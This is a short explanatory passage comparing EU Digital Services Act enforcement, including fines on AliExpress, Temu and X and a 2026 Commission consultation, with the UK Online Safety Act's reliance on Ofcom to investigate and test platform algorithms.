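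Two online shops, AliExpress and Temu, account for 86% of the €870 million in DSA fines, and X accounts for the rest, according to Scott (2026) in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began a six-week consultation on how well the DSA works, including how companies comply and what role outside groups should play in enforcement.

### A different approach in the UK

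The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires platforms to assess risks, but it relies more on the regulator, Ofcom, to investigate platforms. Ofcom can require a company to demonstrate or test its algorithms, and it can commission a report from an outside expert. Unlike EU law, the Act does not require a yearly independent audit or a public database of reasons for individual decisions. Ofcom could use its powers to have a content classifier tested on posts in different dialects, which is more direct than checking a company's procedures. However, this test would happen only if Ofcom asked for it.
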